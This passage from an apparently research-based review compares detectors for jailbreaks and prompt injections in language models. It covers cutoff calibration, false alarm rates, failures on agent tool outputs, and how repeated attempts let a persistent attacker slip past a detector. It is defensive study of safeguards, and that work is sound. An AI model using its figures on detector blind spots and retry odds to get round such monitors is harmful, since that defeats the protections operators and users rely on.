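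The choice of safe questions matters even more at a false alarm rate of 1%. LoD caught at least 99.9% of attacks on each model when the safe questions came from SEED-Bench. With MM-Vet2, it caught 49% on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72% on CogVLM. It caught none of the MML attacks, one of the attack types, on any model, although the 90th-percentile cutoff had caught most of them. A few harmless questions scored higher than these attacks, including a request for code to reproduce a figure.

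### Harmless prompts vary more than the calibration set

Chatbot users may ask about almost anything, whereas an organisation's network carries many similar page loads, logins and backups. Even the subject of a question can change its LoD score. On LLaVA, harmless art questions averaged 0.029 and harmless mathematics questions averaged 0.113.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set MTK's cutoff for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK then flagged 12% of harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat collection with the language model Llama-3, 24% with Llama-2, 25% with Vicuna and 27% with Mistral. Sampling error cannot explain these higher rates, because its standard deviation with 200 calibration prompts is only 1.5 percentage points.

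Setting the cutoff on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate closer to the target. It also showed that some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of a particular type. Tehabsim and colleagues found that replacing some of the malicious reference prompts could improve detection of one type of attack but worsen detection of others.

### Recalibrating only the cutoff

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, tested how much an operator can gain by changing only the cutoff. Their detector, SALLIE, screens text and images for jailbreaks and prompt injections. At each layer, it finds the labelled training examples whose activations are closest to the new input's and calculates what share of them are malicious. The score is the average share over a range of layers.

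This score measures resemblance to known attacks, so a new attack that resembles none of them could score low. The text prompt injections in the test were new examples from a collection also used in training. The other test attacks came from different collections, but they may still have been the same kinds of attack as those in training.

Azov and colleagues chose each configuration to miss as few validation attacks as possible while flagging no more than 0.1% of safe validation inputs. The version with the highest overall F1, 0.87, was built on the model Phi-3.5. It caught all 646 attacks delivered through images but missed 34% of text attacks.

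SALLIE's false alarm rate on images was 11%, about a hundred times the limit used in validation. The rate varied from 5% to 37% among the three sources of safe images. The validation set had 1,000 safe images, too many for sampling error to explain a rate of 11%. The selected cutoff was also very low, so SALLIE flagged an image if an average of 6% of its neighbours were malicious.

In a separate comparison, Azov and colleagues first used the same settings for all the models, including a cutoff strict enough for both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. They then gave each model its own cutoff and left the other settings unchanged. With the scores fixed, the best cutoff under their rule is the lowest one that meets the false alarm limit, which is the 99.9th percentile of the safe inputs' scores.

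| Model and input | Shared cutoff | Own cutoff | F1, shared | F1, own | False alarm rate, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0% |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.5% |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Gemma-3, text | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.3% |
| Gemma-4, images | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.7% |
| Gemma-4, text | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 2.3% |

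On images given to Phi-3.5, the scores already separated attacks from safe inputs almost perfectly, but the shared cutoff was too high. Gemma-3 needed the shared cutoff of 0.90 for images, so a separate cutoff made no difference. The shared settings were chosen without using Gemma-4, but changing only the cutoff made them work well on its images.

After recalibration, four of the six false alarm rates were still above 0.1%. For text on a fourth model, SmolVLM2, no cutoff met the limit even on the validation data.

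### The best detector depends on the false alarm rate

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors that read the prompt's text instead of the protected model's activations. They trained each detector on 694 prompts, repeated the training with three random splits, and tested on three collections not used for training or tuning. The hardest collection combined 339 prompt injections with 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks.

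The table gives results for that collection. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts, computed at a cutoff chosen on validation data. The other columns show the share of attacks caught at each false alarm rate.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.81 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| DeBERTa, a neural language model | 0.73 | 35% | 60% | 64% |
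| RoBERTa, a neural language model | 0.64 | 11% | 35% | 57% |

The simple word-frequency detector has the best macro-F1 and the best detection rate at a 10% false alarm rate, while DeBERTa has the best detection rate at 1% and 5%. DeBERTa's lead at 1% is uncertain because its detection rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three splits. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf tool, caught no attacks in this collection at a 1% false alarm rate, but on a more conventional set of injections it beat the other detectors in the comparison at the same rate.

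Akinrele and Gowda used the test data to find the cutoffs that gave low false alarm rates, so these results show how well each detector could do with an ideal cutoff. The validation set had only 41 harmless prompts, while the conformal rank rule needs at least 99 for a 1% target.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Two detectors had almost the same area under the precision-recall curve, 0.9985 and 0.9979, but the one with the lower area was clearly better at false alarm rates below 10%. The leading detector's precision also fell from 89% to 7% when the base rate of injections fell from one input in ten to one in a thousand.

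### The cost of blocking a legitimate user

An intrusion detector can let a suspicious flow continue while an analyst investigates, but a chatbot user notices a refusal immediately. A 10% false alarm rate would block one harmless prompt in ten. Akinrele and Gowda suggest sending uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a human reviewer, as in a cascade of filters. Human review is practical only if few prompts need it.

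False alarms are more disruptive when a model works as an agent, using tools such as email and calendars to complete a task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on the text that such tools return. At its default cutoff, one detector, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs in the AgentDojo benchmark, including a message confirming a password change. Since one flagged output can stop a task, PIGuard would have blocked 60% of the tasks.

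Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a long task. If each tool output had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, false alarms would stop 39% of tasks that used 50 tool outputs. An operator therefore needs to limit false alarms per task as well as per input.

With its cutoff raised to reduce false alarms to 1%, PIGuard caught only 2% of AgentDojo injections. It caught 95% on another benchmark, BIPIA, at the same false alarm rate, but its training data had included complete BIPIA inputs. The best detector on AgentDojo, Horizon-Labs, had been trained on agent-style inputs. It caught 82% of injections at a 1% false alarm rate and flagged no harmless outputs at its default cutoff.

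### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often query a chatbot many times and see immediately whether each attempt succeeded. If a detector misses 5% of attempts and the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through. A low miss rate per prompt therefore gives limited protection against a persistent attacker.

An operator can respond by counting flagged prompts per account, much as an intrusion detector can group flows by source. If the system suspends an account after five flagged prompts, the attacker has only a 23% chance of getting an attempt through before suspension. With a 1% false alarm rate, about one legitimate user in 7,000 would reach five flags within 50 prompts.

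That last figure also holds only if a user's false alarms are independent of each other. Someone who works on an unusual subject may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, so it would be safer to review an account before suspending it. An attacker can also use several accounts.

Real attackers may do better than the 5% in this example, because they can learn from each refusal. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and so describes the detection rates as upper bounds. Liang and colleagues also say their tests do not cover future attacks designed to manipulate the activations that LoD measures.
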